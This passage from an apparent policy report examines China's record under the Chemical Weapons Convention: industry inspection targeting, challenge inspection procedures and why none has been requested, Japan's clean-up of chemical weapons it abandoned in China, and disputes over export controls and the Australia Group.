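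China would focus other return visits on plants where inspectors had found an uncertainty or an issue requiring further attention, and on plants whose output or number of units had changed a lot. This is a sensible use of a small budget. It would also spare China most return visits to unchanged plants, if China is right that it has had no such issues. In 2024, inspectors recorded issues requiring further attention in 11 of the 200 industry inspections worldwide, and no uncertainties.

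The paper makes a similar request about Schedule 2. Manufacturers have been replacing flame retardants that contain halogens such as bromine, and many of the substitutes belong to a group of Schedule 2 chemicals called 2B04. Plants handling that group now account for 60 to 70 per cent of declared Schedule 2 facilities. China wants the Secretariat to reassess the risk these plants pose and reinspect them less often. Schedule 2 inspections are the part of China's burden that can still grow, because the yearly ceiling does not cover them.

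### The case for aiming at relevant plants

Other governments and the OPCW's leadership have long thought that OCPFs receive too little attention. Rogelio Pfirter, then Director-General, said in 2005 that the effort at these plants was "still very low" for their number, as quoted in Arms Control Today's *Interview With OPCW Director-General Rogelio Pfirter*. The 2008 review conference agreed it was desirable to direct these inspections towards more relevant plants, and the Council repeated the point in 2010.

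They accept much of what China says about average risk. Most OCPFs make ordinary products in equipment that would be of little use for weapons. But calling the whole category low-risk overlooks the minority that have several production units, can switch between products and already handle phosphorus or fluorine compounds. When inspectors visit a large single-product plant for the sake of geographical balance, they use up an inspection that could have gone to one of these plants.

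There are good reasons to keep some of the balance. If inspectors went only to the plants with the highest scores, a government could work out which plants they would never visit. Countries might also be less willing to pay for a system that inspected only a handful of them. The State Department itself told its delegates in 2009 to support keeping a mix of high-, medium- and low-relevance plants.

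China's proposal on old inspections goes further than that balance requires. There are about 137 OCPF inspections a year, so a second visit to a plant in a small country often replaces a first visit somewhere else. The largest group of plants not yet inspected is almost certainly in China.

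## Challenge inspections and their limits

A challenge inspection can take inspectors to a site the host government never declared, such as an army base or a university laboratory. China has been legally required to accept these inspections since 1997, but no member state has ever requested one, in China or anywhere else.

### From the request to the fence

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*) creates the right to demand an inspection. Part X of the convention's verification annex (*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*) sets the timetable.

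A member sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. The request must include the country, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, the rule the member thinks the country has broken, and the information behind that suspicion. The member can withhold the exact location until shortly before the team arrives. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and passes it to the accused government at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive.

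The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope, and only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, vote to stop it. The accuser and the accused may not vote. If both sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them vote no or abstain.

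After that, things move more slowly than the 12 hours' notice suggests. If the team lands as early as the rules allow, and the two sides disagree about the boundary of an undeclared site, these are the latest permitted times:

| Hours after the government learns the location | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 | The government starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 48 | The inspectors reach the boundary and watch the exits themselves |
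| 120 | The inspectors get inside |
| 204 | The inspection ends, unless the government agrees to extend it |

The requesting member draws the boundary at least ten metres outside any building. The inspected government may propose a different boundary, but it must enclose all of the original, so the government cannot shrink the site. It can, however, use a larger boundary to keep inspectors further from the buildings while the two sides negotiate, for up to 72 hours. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, adds that a much larger boundary would give a government more places to hide things. To prevent this, the new boundary should normally stay close to the original under the annex's rules.

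While they wait, the inspectors can photograph traffic, check lorries on their way out, and take air, soil and wastewater samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the boundary. They may not search people who leave, or their private cars. A reactor would be hard to remove under these conditions, but a scientist could walk out with a vial or a memory stick.

Declared plants that handle scheduled chemicals must admit inspectors much sooner. The team has to reach the boundary within 24 hours of landing and can enter after a briefing of at most three hours. This faster procedure does not apply to OCPFs, which make up most of China's declared plants.

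A government can take up to 120 hours to let inspectors in after learning the location of a challenge inspection, the same as the minimum notice for a routine inspection of an "other chemical production facility" (OCPF). A challenge inspection is more intrusive mainly because it can take place anywhere and because inspectors watch the site's exits for most of that time.

### Access to a sensitive site

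Once at the site, the team negotiates with the government over what it may see. The government must allow "the greatest degree of access", taking account of its constitutional rules on property and searches. It may restrict access to protect national security, but not to hide a violation. If it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion another way.

If inspectors were looking for nerve agent at a missile base, officers could cover the missiles and lift part of a cover to show what kind of object is underneath. They could also let the team look into a closed room from the doorway. Companies can protect their secrets much as they do in routine inspections. At both military and commercial sites, the government can limit sample testing to whether scheduled chemicals are present.

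That last restriction would be a serious problem in a case like the one American officials make against China. Fentanyl is not on any of the convention's schedules, so the test would not report it even if the sample contained a large amount. The inspectors could object that the test had not resolved the suspicion, and the Chinese government would then have to provide other evidence. But nobody at the site could overrule the government if it provided too little.

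The inspectors have 84 hours inside the site. None of them may come from the accusing or the accused country. The accuser can propose an observer, and if the accused country refuses, the final report must record the refusal. The team sends a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its base and a final one within about a month. Both describe what the inspectors found and how much access they had.

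The Council then considers whether the inspected country broke the Convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the government kept inspectors out of part of the site, the members have to decide how to interpret that.

### Why no member has asked

In July 2025, the Director-General confirmed in the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) that no member had requested a challenge inspection since 1997. There is no sign of a request after that update. The Director-General told the Council that October that the Secretariat may not start an investigation on its own initiative (OPCW, 2025).

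Even members making grave accusations have chosen milder steps than a challenge inspection. In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden said that epibatidine, a frog toxin, had killed Alexei Navalny, who died in a Russian prison in 2024. Russia dismissed the charge as absurd, according to Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note* (2026). Also in February, FDD (2026) urged the United States and its partners to push for an OPCW investigation inside Russia.

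On 5 March the five countries instead asked the Council to obtain a clarification from Russia. A government must provide one within ten days, and Russia answered in eight. If a member's doubts are not settled within 60 days of its request, it may ask for a special session of the Conference. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026) shows that France wrote to the Council again 60 days after the request.

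Greengarden, then a law student at Georgetown University, discusses several reasons for this caution. One is that inspectors might find nothing, and a government that had moved its weapons in time could then present the report as proof of innocence. The accuser could ask for another inspection, since the Convention sets no limit on requests, but a second request would look much more like abuse after the first inspection had found nothing.

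Another limit is that the state requesting an inspection must supply information. In 2000 the United States accused Iran of holding several thousand tons of chemical agent but never asked for an inspection. Jonathan Tucker, an American specialist, suspected that Washington did not want to expose its intelligence. A request about China would raise the same difficulty, because it would have to identify a particular site, if possible with precise coordinates, and the United States has named no institute in its public findings on Chinese drug and toxin research.

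Accusers also have to expect retaliation. Greengarden suggests that several countries could make a request together, and expects the Council to reject a baseless request made in revenge. That seems too optimistic, because the Council would need 31 votes to stop the retaliatory request, just as it would to stop the original. If the United States demanded entry to a Chinese military laboratory, China could demand entry to an American one and would need only a small minority of the Council to prevent it from blocking the request.

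Syria shows how strong these deterrents are. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three suspected chemical weapons sites without first requesting a challenge inspection. OPCW inspectors had visited one of them, the Barzah research centre, under a special decision of the Council, and had found no scheduled chemicals in samples from the two most recent visits. Greengarden notes that Syria had 38 days' warning before the first visit. A challenge inspection would have given Syria much less warning, but another clean result would still have embarrassed the three governments.

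The U.S. State Department said in 2022 that in most cases it would raise concerns through diplomatic channels before taking the "escalatory step" of a challenge inspection. This approach makes sense for a mistake in a declaration, which a phone call might clear up, but it works less well when the other country postpones or cancels meetings, as China did.

Long disuse has also left practical gaps. By the end of May 2025, 51 members had not told the OPCW where an inspection team could enter their country, and 107 had not told it which radio frequencies the team could use. The Secretariat trains for these missions, and inspectors practised with live chemical agents in Slovakia that month. But it limits most appointments to seven years, which makes it harder to keep experienced staff, although it can now rehire former inspectors.

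### The limits in American law

The Convention gives no government the right to refuse a challenge inspection. However, a US law of October 1998 lets the president deny an inspection that "may cause a threat to U.S. national security interests", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a November 2003 briefing.

The Senate had set other limits when it approved the treaty in 1997. Samples taken in the United States may not go to laboratories abroad, and a challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant if the site's owner does not consent.

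The warrant requirement is the easiest of these limits to defend, because the Convention allows for constitutional rules on searches. It could still cause trouble, since an American judge would normally want evidence of a crime and the government requesting the inspection might have only a suspicion. The ban on exporting samples protects trade secrets, but it prevents the OPCW from using most of its approved laboratories. Inspectors would have to rely on their mobile equipment or laboratories in the United States.

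The U.S. president's power to refuse an inspection is the most serious problem. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service argued that using it could put the United States in breach of the Convention. They also warned that the power would encourage other countries to adopt similar exemptions even if no president used it.

China could cite the American law to try to keep inspectors out of a military laboratory. The argument would be legally weak, because Congress cannot change China's obligations under the treaty. It might still be effective in The Hague, particularly if the United States had requested the inspection.

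### China's position since 1997

In its 2003 position paper, China said that challenge inspections, properly applied, would play "a unique role in deterring and checking" violations, and it has not asked members to abolish them. But it wanted members who abused the right to request them to bear "political, legal and economic consequences", which is more than the Convention provides. China had reason to worry about false accusations, because in 1993 the United States had wrongly suspected its ship *Yinhe* of carrying weapons ingredients.

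In a separate paper for the 2008 review conference, China described challenge inspections as a tool for exceptional circumstances, with "special political ramifications", and again asked for ways to prevent or punish abuse. China also pointed to the consultation, clarification and cooperation that Article IX encourages.

Members disagree about whether those steps are compulsory. Greengarden, citing a 2001 article by Tucker, reports that China, Iran and Russia thought a member could request an inspection only after exhausting every form of consultation. China's 2003 paper says only that members "should make every possible effort" to talk.

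The European Union rejected the stricter reading, and the text supports the EU's position. The paragraph on consultations begins by saying that it does not affect the right to a challenge inspection. During the negotiations, the drafters also changed "shall make every effort" to "should, whenever possible, first make every effort". If consultation were compulsory, a government could put off an inspection for years by prolonging the talks.

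More recently, China has said little about challenge inspections. Its *Upholding Multilateralism, Solidarity and Cooperation at the OPCW* (2025) does not mention them and repeats Beijing's call for decisions by consensus. A challenge inspection does not need consensus, because one member can start it and only a large majority can stop it.

Refusing a challenge inspection would be awkward for Beijing. In 2023 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs insisted that the OPCW handle allegations of chemical weapons use strictly according to the Convention and its verification annex. Both provide for challenge inspections, so China could not object that a majority of member states had invented the procedure.

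China's 701 inspections show that its officials can get a foreign team through an airport and to a remote site on time, which would also be useful in a challenge inspection. They don't show how China would respond to a challenge inspection, because routine inspectors visit sites China has declared and come without an accusation. China admitted the OPCW to a military facility for a technical visit in 2019, but it had declared that facility too. It has never had to open an undeclared military site to foreign inspectors because another government suspected a violation there.

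Other members' conduct is just as untested. The United States hosted a practice inspection in 2001, but a rehearsal with a willing host is a much easier test than a real request. China might be able to limit what inspectors saw without refusing a real request outright. It could admit the team, argue about the boundary for three days and cover much of what was inside. The Council would then have to judge whether China had made a reasonable effort to answer the accusation.

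## Chemical weapons Japan abandoned in China

China complains that routine inspections fall too heavily on its factories, but it wants the OPCW to do more at the sites where Japan is digging up and destroying the chemical shells and drums that its army left in China in 1945. Japan pays for the work, China supervises it and OPCW inspectors verify it. The inspectors had made 146 visits by April 2023.

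### What the Japanese army left

Japanese forces began using chemical weapons in China in 1937. *Social and Environmental Aspects of Abandoned Chemical Weapons in China* (Deng and Evans, 1997) cites an estimate of 80,000 casualties and 10,000 deaths by the end of the war. The Chinese government puts the casualties at more than 200,000. Its count of documented attacks rose from 1,241 in a 2023 paper by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs to 1,791 in the 2025 white paper and more than 2,000 in Xinhua's *China urges Japan to speed up destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026). Its casualty figure did not change, so that figure is probably rough.

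In August 1945 Tokyo feared that the advancing Soviet army would find its unused chemical weapons. One Japanese unit threw drums of chemical agent off a railway bridge into the Nen River, and another buried more than 200 drums in two pits. *旧軍化学兵器の調査について* (Kaneko et al., 2025), an account by engineers at a Japanese survey company, lists mustard agent, lewisite and vomiting agents among the Japanese army's chemicals. Lewisite, like mustard, blisters the skin. Lewisite and the vomiting agents contain arsenic, which complicates the clean-up because heat can break down the agent but not the arsenic.

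Many of the people these weapons have injured since then did not know what they had found. In 1970 farmers in Heilongjiang, in the north-east, tried to turn a shell into a farm tool, as they often did with ordinary explosive shells, but this one contained mustard and lewisite. In 1987 workers in the same province set fire to a barrel of unknown liquid to identify it. The liquid was mustard agent, and it injured more than 200 people. In 1991 phosgene leaking from mortar rounds in the grounds of a junior high school made 20 people ill.

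The accidents continued after the Convention took effect. In August 2003 builders in Qiqihar dug up drums of mustard agent. The agent killed one person and injured more than 40. That October, President Hu Jintao told Japan's prime minister, Junichiro Koizumi, that officials had agreed on a response. In June 2008 scrap workers broke open wartime containers of phosgene, which killed three people and injured 15, according to reports collected by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

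China says the weapons have caused more than 2,000 casualties since the war, the same figure it gave in 1992. Deng and Evans could trace only about 500 injuries and five or six deaths to particular accidents, though they did not claim their list was complete. Victims have had little success in Japanese courts. Japan says its 1972 communiqué with China settled all war claims, and in May 2009 its Supreme Court rejected two appeals for compensation.

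### Why the estimates differ

In 1992 China said that 2 million chemical munitions remained on its territory, 1.8 million of them in Jilin province. Four years later a Japanese diplomat, Shigekazu Sato, reported that Japanese members of a joint survey team put the number in Jilin at 700,000. By 1999 Japan was using 700,000 as the figure for the whole country, according to a government notice reproduced by the American research group FAS in *Budget for the Destruction of Abandoned Chemical Weapons in China* (1999).

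Later estimates were lower still. The largest known burial site is Haerbaling, near Dunhua in Jilin. The declared figure for it is 300,000 to 400,000 munitions, and the OPCW (2017) used an estimate of 330,000. In 2025 Japan's Cabinet Office, which runs the clean-up, said the excavation suggested a total between 100,000 and 200,000. Workers had recovered 100,163 by March 2026, which already exceeds the low end of that range.

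These figures differ mainly because most of the shells were still underground. Each government also has an interest in its own figure, since a larger number means a larger bill for Japan. The counts may also cover slightly different things. In 1959 and 1960 Chinese workers drained more than 200,000 munitions in Heilongjiang and put the agent in two tanks, which together held 74 tons. The drained shells no longer contain the agent, but someone still has to destroy what is in the tanks.

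Japan did not bury all the weapons where workers are now finding them. Between 1951 and 1963, a committee in Dunhua County oversaw the burial, in two pits, of shells found there and in other parts of China. These are almost certainly the pits at Haerbaling. If so, Chinese officials always knew where the largest deposit was, though not how many shells it held.

### The duties of each side

Under the Convention, Japan must supply everything needed to destroy the weapons, and China must provide "appropriate cooperation", a term it does not define. The Convention also forbids members to destroy chemical weapons by dumping them in water, burying them or burning them in open pits, as the Japanese Cabinet Office notes in *Abandoned Chemical Weapons (ACW) projects in China*. Japan therefore has to build special plants in China.

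The two governments set the practical terms in a memorandum of 30 July 1999, signed for China by Wang Yi, who later became foreign minister. In it Japan accepted responsibility for the weapons both sides had already confirmed as Japanese and for any they confirmed later. Before the joint surveys of the 1990s, Japan had said there was too little evidence of who owned the weapons and had admitted sending only incapacitating agents such as tear gas to China.

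FAS's *Signing of the Memorandum of Understanding between Japan and China* (1999) reproduces Tokyo's summary of the other terms. Japan agreed to obey Chinese law and, in principle, to meet Chinese environmental standards. China agreed to let Japan destroy the weapons on Chinese territory. The two sides would decide together where to build the plants, which technology to use and how long the work should take, so neither could easily speed it up alone. Japan would provide compensation for any accident during destruction, after talks with China. A second memorandum, in April 2012, covered the work after the treaty's final deadline.

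China's ambassador, Shen, described China's consent in March 2026 as an enormous concession to a Japanese request. It spared Japan from hosting destruction plants near its own towns for shells held in China. But China also benefited, because moving corroded, leaking munitions to Japan would have endangered people in China.

### From the ground to the destruction plant

Work at a new site often starts when someone finds a suspected weapon by chance. China informs Japan, and a joint team investigates whether the object is a Japanese chemical weapon. The teams work in mountains, riverbeds and city districts. Most of the shells are badly corroded or misshapen, and some could still explode. In the north, winter prevents much of the digging.

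Experts then identify and pack each item before it goes to a storehouse. Japan declares the confirmed weapons to the OPCW, whose inspectors can visit the storehouses. The plants detonate shells by heating them in closed chambers. The heat destroys the chemical agent, but the arsenic and other hazardous waste need separate treatment, which began at Haerbaling in August 2023.

Japan started destroying the weapons in 2010 with a mobile plant at Nanjing. It later destroyed weapons at Shijiazhuang, Wuhan and Harbin, so it did not have to carry every shell to one place. A fixed plant at Haerbaling opened in December 2014. Japan told the OPCW's 2023 review conference that in October 2022 it had begun using larger chambers there, with 12 times the capacity of the earlier chamber of the same type.

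The OPCW verifies the work through inspectors' visits, monitoring and recording equipment, and document checks. On-site inspections stopped during the pandemic, and in 2022 inspectors viewed Haerbaling by remote link instead. This maintained some oversight, though remote inspectors depend on their hosts to point the camera. On-site inspections resumed in April 2023 at storehouses in Jiujiang and Wuhan.

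### Four missed deadlines

| Deadline | Where it came from | Progress around that time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2007 | The Convention's ten-year limit | Destruction had not begun |
| April 2012 | The Convention's 15-year limit | A mobile plant had been working since 2010 |
| End of 2016 | Plan of February 2012 | About 46,000 items destroyed by May 2017 |
| End of 2022 | Plan of March 2017 | 65,894 items destroyed by early April 2023 |
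| End of 2027 | Plan of October 2022 | 149,378 items destroyed by the end of February 2026 |

Japan caused much of the early delay. Its government had given the work, without competitive bidding, to a subsidiary of the consulting firm Pacific Consultants International. A scandal over the contract broke in 2007, and the firm withdrew the following March. In April 2008 Tokyo prosecutors arrested four of its executives, accusing them of misusing 300 million yen meant for the clean-up. The sum was small compared with the project's total cost, which had reached about 3.1 billion euros by March 2022. The lost time mattered more, because Japan had already missed the first deadline without destroying anything.

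Japan does not accept that all these dates have the same legal force. Its Cabinet Office argues that the Convention has special rules for abandoned weapons and that the final deadline for ordinary stockpiles does not apply to them in the same way. In February 2012 the Executive Council let the work continue under plans that Japan and China submitted together.

China agreed to the later plans, so it can hardly object that the work continued past 2012. That agreement did not mean China accepted the reasons for the delay. The plans also give Japan some flexibility. The OPCW's *Destruction Plan Beyond the Year 2022 for the Chemical Weapons Abandoned* (2022) says that Japan "plans to complete" most of the work by the end of 2027. The two sides may propose a new timetable, subject to the Council's approval, if neither is to blame for a delay or if they destroy newly declared weapons first.

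### How much remains

Japan's ambassador reported the latest totals in March 2026: Japan had declared 183,133 items by the end of February and had destroyed 149,378 of them, or 82 per cent (Michii 2026, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador MICHII Rokuichiro*).

| Date | Items declared | Items destroyed | Declared items left |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 98,293 | 65,894 | 32,399 |
| August 2025 | 163,714 | About 133,659 | About 30,055 |
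| February 2026 | 183,133 | 149,378 | 33,755 |

The August 2025 figures come from the Embassy of Japan in the Netherlands. Beijing does not seem to dispute Japan's counts. In April 2025 a Chinese spokesman, quoted by China Daily, gave totals of about 150,000 weapons recovered and 120,000 destroyed, but called the work seriously behind schedule.

The 82 per cent is a share of the weapons Japan has declared, which excludes the unknown number of shells still in the ground or in rivers. Between April 2023 and February 2026 Japan destroyed about 83,000 items and declared about 85,000 new ones, so the backlog of declared weapons grew slightly. Japan would have destroyed about 21 per cent of all the weapons it abandoned in China if its old estimate of 700,000 were right, and about 7 per cent if China's 1992 figure of 2 million were right.

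By March 2025 more than half of the recovered items had come from outside Haerbaling, according to Japan's Cabinet Office. The number recovered outside Haerbaling rose from 3,447 in the year to March 2024 to 17,405 in the following year. By 2023 people had found Japanese weapons at more than 120 sites in 18 Chinese provinces, regions and municipalities.

### The 2027 target

Whether Japan can finish at Haerbaling on time depends on how many shells the pits contain. In the year to March 2026, workers there recovered 27,369 shells and destroyed 30,757, both records, according to Japan's Cabinet Office. At that rate, they would have recovered a total of about 148,000 by the end of 2027, which would be enough if the number is near the middle of Japan's range. If the OPCW's figure of 330,000 is right, the digging would last until about 2034.

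Even success at Haerbaling would leave other abandoned weapons to destroy. The 2027 target also covers weapons in storehouses elsewhere that Japan had declared by the end of 2022. But the plan gives no final date for Liaoyuan in Jilin, where destruction should have begun in early 2026, for the difficult excavations at Jiamusi, Shangzhi and Hunchun, or for weapons not yet found.

Chinese officials now cite Japan's falling spending on the disposal project. At the OPCW conference in November 2025, Japan reported that this spending had dropped by 6.8 per cent that year, according to Xinhua's *China urges Japan to speed up disposal of abandoned chemical weapons* (2025). A year later the Chinese delegation said that Japan had cut its 2026 budget for the project by another 22 per cent while its defence budget kept rising.

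The budget had already fallen from a record 62.5 billion yen in fiscal 2022 to 48.2 billion in fiscal 2024, according to Japan's Cabinet Office. If the two later percentages refer to the same budget, Japan now spends a little over half of what it did in 2022. The cuts come as a deadline approaches, but output at Haerbaling reached records while the budget was falling, probably because Japan had already paid for the new chambers. The cuts would matter more at places like Jiamusi, where the teams need better ways to find and recover weapons.

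The work is still dangerous. On 26 May 2026, shells ruptured during operations in Jilin and contaminated the arms of two Japanese workers, according to an Anadolu report in CBW Magazine's *Chemical and Biological News* (2026). Chinese staff gave the workers first aid and took them to hospital. Their injuries were not life-threatening, and they returned to Japan three days later.

### Burial sites, soil and blame

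China's main complaint is that Japan has never said exactly where the weapons are. Chinese officials say this leaves them waiting for accidental discoveries, which puts people at risk and slows the clean-up. Japan says it has handed over all the information it has. In 1993 it gave China material on wartime production and troop locations. In 2005 it provided information about arsenals and depots, along with statements by former soldiers, and in 2006 and 2007 it added six interviews with former military personnel.

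Japan has told the OPCW that it did this "regardless of the Convention". That makes its help sound more voluntary than it is, because the Convention obliges an abandoning state to provide all available information. But much of the information may no longer exist. According to an article on 81.cn, a Chinese military website, the sites are hard to locate because Japan destroyed incriminating records before its defeat. If so, Japan is to blame for the missing records but can't supply them now, even if it wants to. New witnesses are also unlikely, since a soldier who was 20 in 1945 would now be over 100.

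The dispute over soil and water is harder to settle. China wants Japan to clean up land and water polluted by leaking weapons. Japan says it treats the hazardous waste from its own operations and monitors the air. The 2022 plan sets dates for destroying munitions but none for cleaning up soil, and the Convention's definition of destruction covers chemicals and weapons, not the surrounding land. China therefore has a strong moral claim but a less certain legal one. In 2023 it asked for the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board to study the question, which would at least give both sides some independent evidence.

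Japan blames the slow pace on the pandemic, the weather and the poor state of the shells. These are real problems, and operations did stop in 2020. But workers at Haerbaling never recovered more than 8,240 munitions in a year before the larger chambers opened, and in the year to March 2026 they recovered more than three times that many. The added plant capacity seems to have made a large difference, and Japan was responsible for paying for it. This supports China's claim that Japan invested too little for many years, though it does not show that Japan is still investing too little at Haerbaling.

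### China's demand for more inspections

In 2023 China asked the review conference to reaffirm the importance of OPCW visits and inspections at the destruction plants and to maintain enough funding for verification. In November 2025 China's delegation asked the OPCW to strengthen its monitoring and verification. The white paper that China's State Council Information Office published that month also called for "political review", meaning pressure from other governments as well as technical checks. Uganda, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, also asked for stronger OPCW supervision.

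These inspections take place on Chinese soil, and China's armed forces take part in the work. The defence ministry has its own office for the weapons, and the head of that office met a delegation from the Executive Council in 2017. But the inspectors check Japanese declarations and plants, so China risks far less than it would by opening its own military research to them. More inspections would give China a better independent record of what Japan has done. They would do little to speed up the digging, since inspectors do not search for shells or pay for new equipment.

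For many years the two governments presented the clean-up as a joint effort. After the 2017 visit, the Council's chairman praised the "good level of cooperation" between them. In a paper the OPCW (2022) circulated, China still wrote of "positive progress" through joint efforts, although it also said Japan would miss its next deadline.

That language has since become harsher. In March 2026 Shen said that Japan had repeatedly betrayed China's goodwill, and in the same passage attacked the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan and warned of "neo-militarism" in Japan. In July, according to the People's Daily, Liu Jinsong, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's Asia department, went to Haerbaling and urged Japan to put more into the work.

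In November China showed a documentary, *Return Our Clean Land*, at the OPCW conference and held an event that drew more than 100 representatives from over 40 countries, including the United States. China's ambassador presented Japan with what Xinhua called a "responsibility list", which covered Japan's attitude to history, its budget and the speed of its work. The next day Chen Xi, a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson, accused right-wing forces in Japan of claiming that the weapons had become harmless (蔺, 2026, *China urges Japan to accelerate disposal of abandoned chemical weapons*).

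China had good reason to complain about the missed deadlines long before relations soured. But its complaints have become much harsher during the years when the clean-up has moved fastest, so the quarrel over Taiwan and Japan's defence spending probably explains the change in tone better than anything that has happened at Haerbaling.

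## Export controls, the Australia Group and the right to trade in chemicals

In March 2026 Shen urged "certain states" to lift their unilateral sanctions and stop restricting the peaceful use of chemistry. China has made versions of this complaint since 1992. It argues that countries that open their chemical plants to inspectors should be free to trade in chemicals, and the Convention partly supports this argument.

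### What Article XI promises

The Convention's trade article, reproduced in *Article XI* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives members the right to make, keep, transfer and use chemicals. They agree to help with the "fullest possible exchange" of chemicals, equipment and know-how for peaceful purposes. They may not use the Convention to justify measures that it does not provide for or permit. They also may not keep restrictions among themselves, "including those in any international agreements", that impede peaceful trade and are incompatible with their obligations.

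The text comes closest to mentioning the Australia Group in its phrase about international agreements. But the ban covers only restrictions that are "incompatible" with a member's obligations, and one of those obligations is never to help anyone make chemical weapons. A government can therefore defend almost any export control by saying that it helps meet that obligation. The article does not create a body to decide whether the government is right.

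### Selling to countries outside the Convention

The negotiators also used trade to make it costly to stay out. Johan Rautenbach and Vanya Kumar, two OPCW officials, set out the rules in a chapter of *International Export Regulations and Controls*:

| Chemicals | Members' trade with non-members |
|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Banned |
| Schedule 2 | Exports allowed with an end-use certificate at first; all trade banned since 29 April 2000 |
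| Schedule 3 | Exports allowed with an end-use certificate |
| Unlisted chemicals | No specific limit |

An end-use certificate is a promise by the buyer's government that the chemicals will serve only peaceful purposes and stay in the country, and it must state the quantities and name the final users. Even when trading with each other, members may acquire Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medicine or protection, may each hold no more than a tonne in total, and may not re-export what they import. The exporting and importing governments must both notify the OPCW 30 days before a shipment.

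If China had stayed outside the convention, its companies could not have traded Schedule 2 chemicals with any member after April 2000. Textile dyers use some of these chemicals, and others are flame retardants. China would also have needed certificates to import Schedule 3 chemicals such as triethanolamine, an ingredient of cosmetics and cement. It imported enough triethanolamine in 1999 for the government to appoint special trading companies to handle it.

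The direct cost of staying out would still have been smaller than the size of China's chemical industry suggests. Industry does not make Schedule 2 chemicals in large commercial quantities. China could have kept selling Schedule 3 chemicals abroad, because the certificate rule applies to members' exports. The treaty would have placed no new restriction on its trade in unlisted chemicals, which most of its declared plants make. China's potential losses are hard to price because members report their trade in scheduled chemicals to the OPCW by quantity, not value.

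A growing exporter also had to consider possible future restrictions. FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces a clause requiring members, five years after the Convention took effect, to consider further measures on Schedule 3 exports to non-members. Members have not banned those exports, but a Chinese official in the 1990s could not have counted on that.

### The Australia Group

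The Australia Group is older than the Convention. In 1984 a UN mission found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had bought many of the materials through ordinary trade, so several governments began to require licences for the chemicals involved. But their rules differed, and buyers tried to exploit the gaps. Australia proposed that these governments align their controls, and 15 countries met in Brussels in June 1985.

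The Group has no treaty and no binding rules. Its members agree on common lists of chemicals, equipment and biological materials, and each decides for itself whether to license a sale. *20 Years of Australia Group Cooperation* (2005), published by Romania's National Agency for Export Controls, describes two further practices. Under a "catch-all" rule, a government can require a licence for an unlisted item if it may be intended for a weapons programme. Under a "no undercut" rule, before approving a sale, a member consults any other member that has refused essentially the same one. A buyer refused by one member may therefore find it hard to buy from the others.

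### China's case against the Group

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs submitted a position paper on peaceful uses to the OPCW in 2023. The paper accuses "certain countries" of stretching the idea of national security for ideological reasons and abusing export controls, but it does not name the Australia Group. It also says that developing countries face excessive restrictions on materials, equipment and technology. China and the Non-Aligned Movement proposed a plan of action on Article XI in 2007 and again in 2013, but members never adopted one and have taken no new decision on the article since 2011.

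Some of China's demands in the paper are rhetorical. For example, China wants the review conference to call peaceful use a basic human right, although Article XI gives its rights to states. Its practical demands are a mechanism to review cases in which one member refuses to export to another, regular reports from members on their refusals, and reports from the Secretariat on how well governments are carrying out the article.

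The complaint that the Group is a closed club had some support outside China from the start. An editorial of September 1993, *The Australia Group and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, pointed out that the Group's 25 members included no African country and only one each from Asia, eastern Europe and Latin America. It warned that even countries in full compliance would see such a group as discriminatory. The Group has since grown to 42 countries and the European Union, but most of the countries added are European. In 2005 it still had no African member, and its only Latin American member was Argentina.

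China can also cite a pledge the Group's members made on 6 August 1992, two weeks before Hou told the negotiators what Beijing disliked in the draft treaty. They promised to review their restrictions, with the aim of removing them for members of the Convention "acting in full compliance" with it. The editorial described the Group as a stop-gap and argued that if the Convention created enough confidence, governments could monitor the trade without blocking it. More than thirty years later, the Group still maintains and updates its lists.

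But the pledge was conditional, and each government decides for itself whether another country meets the condition. The United States, which declines to certify that China complies, could say that it never promised China anything. To Beijing, this looks like a rule that lets the country making an accusation also decide whether it is true.

### The reply based on the Convention

The Group's members answer that the Convention itself obliges them to control exports. Article I forbids them from helping anyone, in any way, to make chemical weapons. Article VI requires them to ensure that toxic chemicals and their precursors are transferred only for permitted purposes. Romania's National Agency for Export Controls presents export licensing as a way to meet both duties.

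Following the Convention's schedules would not be enough to meet them. Rautenbach and Kumar note that the schedules guide verification and do not define a chemical weapon. A company that knowingly sells an unscheduled ingredient to a nerve agent programme is helping to make weapons just as much as one that sells a scheduled chemical. In 1998 the Australia Group's list included 20 such unscheduled ingredients.

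One of these chemicals was phosphorus pentasulphide. In May 1998 the Telegraph, a British newspaper, reported that the Chinese state company Sinochem had secretly agreed to supply Iran's Defense Industries Organization with 500 tons of it, which would help Iran make the nerve agent VX. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies summarizes the report, which Iran denied. The chemical is also used in lubricants and pesticides, and selling it to Iran for those purposes would have been lawful. The Convention's schedules do not list it, so they would not have prompted a Chinese official to ask how Iran planned to use it.

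The Group also says its controls barely affect trade, because members refuse a sale only when they have a well-founded concern that the goods will end up in a weapons programme. Outsiders can't check this without a public record of refusals. China's proposal for regular reports would help, and members could give totals without naming suppliers or revealing intelligence. Members would find it much harder to accept a body that reviewed individual refusals, because they would have to explain what they know. Governments hesitate to request challenge inspections for the same reason.

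The Australia Group has the better legal argument for having export controls at all, including on unlisted chemicals. China's strongest point is that the governments refusing exports are not accountable to anyone outside the Group. China's good record in industry inspections doesn't settle the dispute, because inspectors check what a plant makes and do not track its products to customers abroad.

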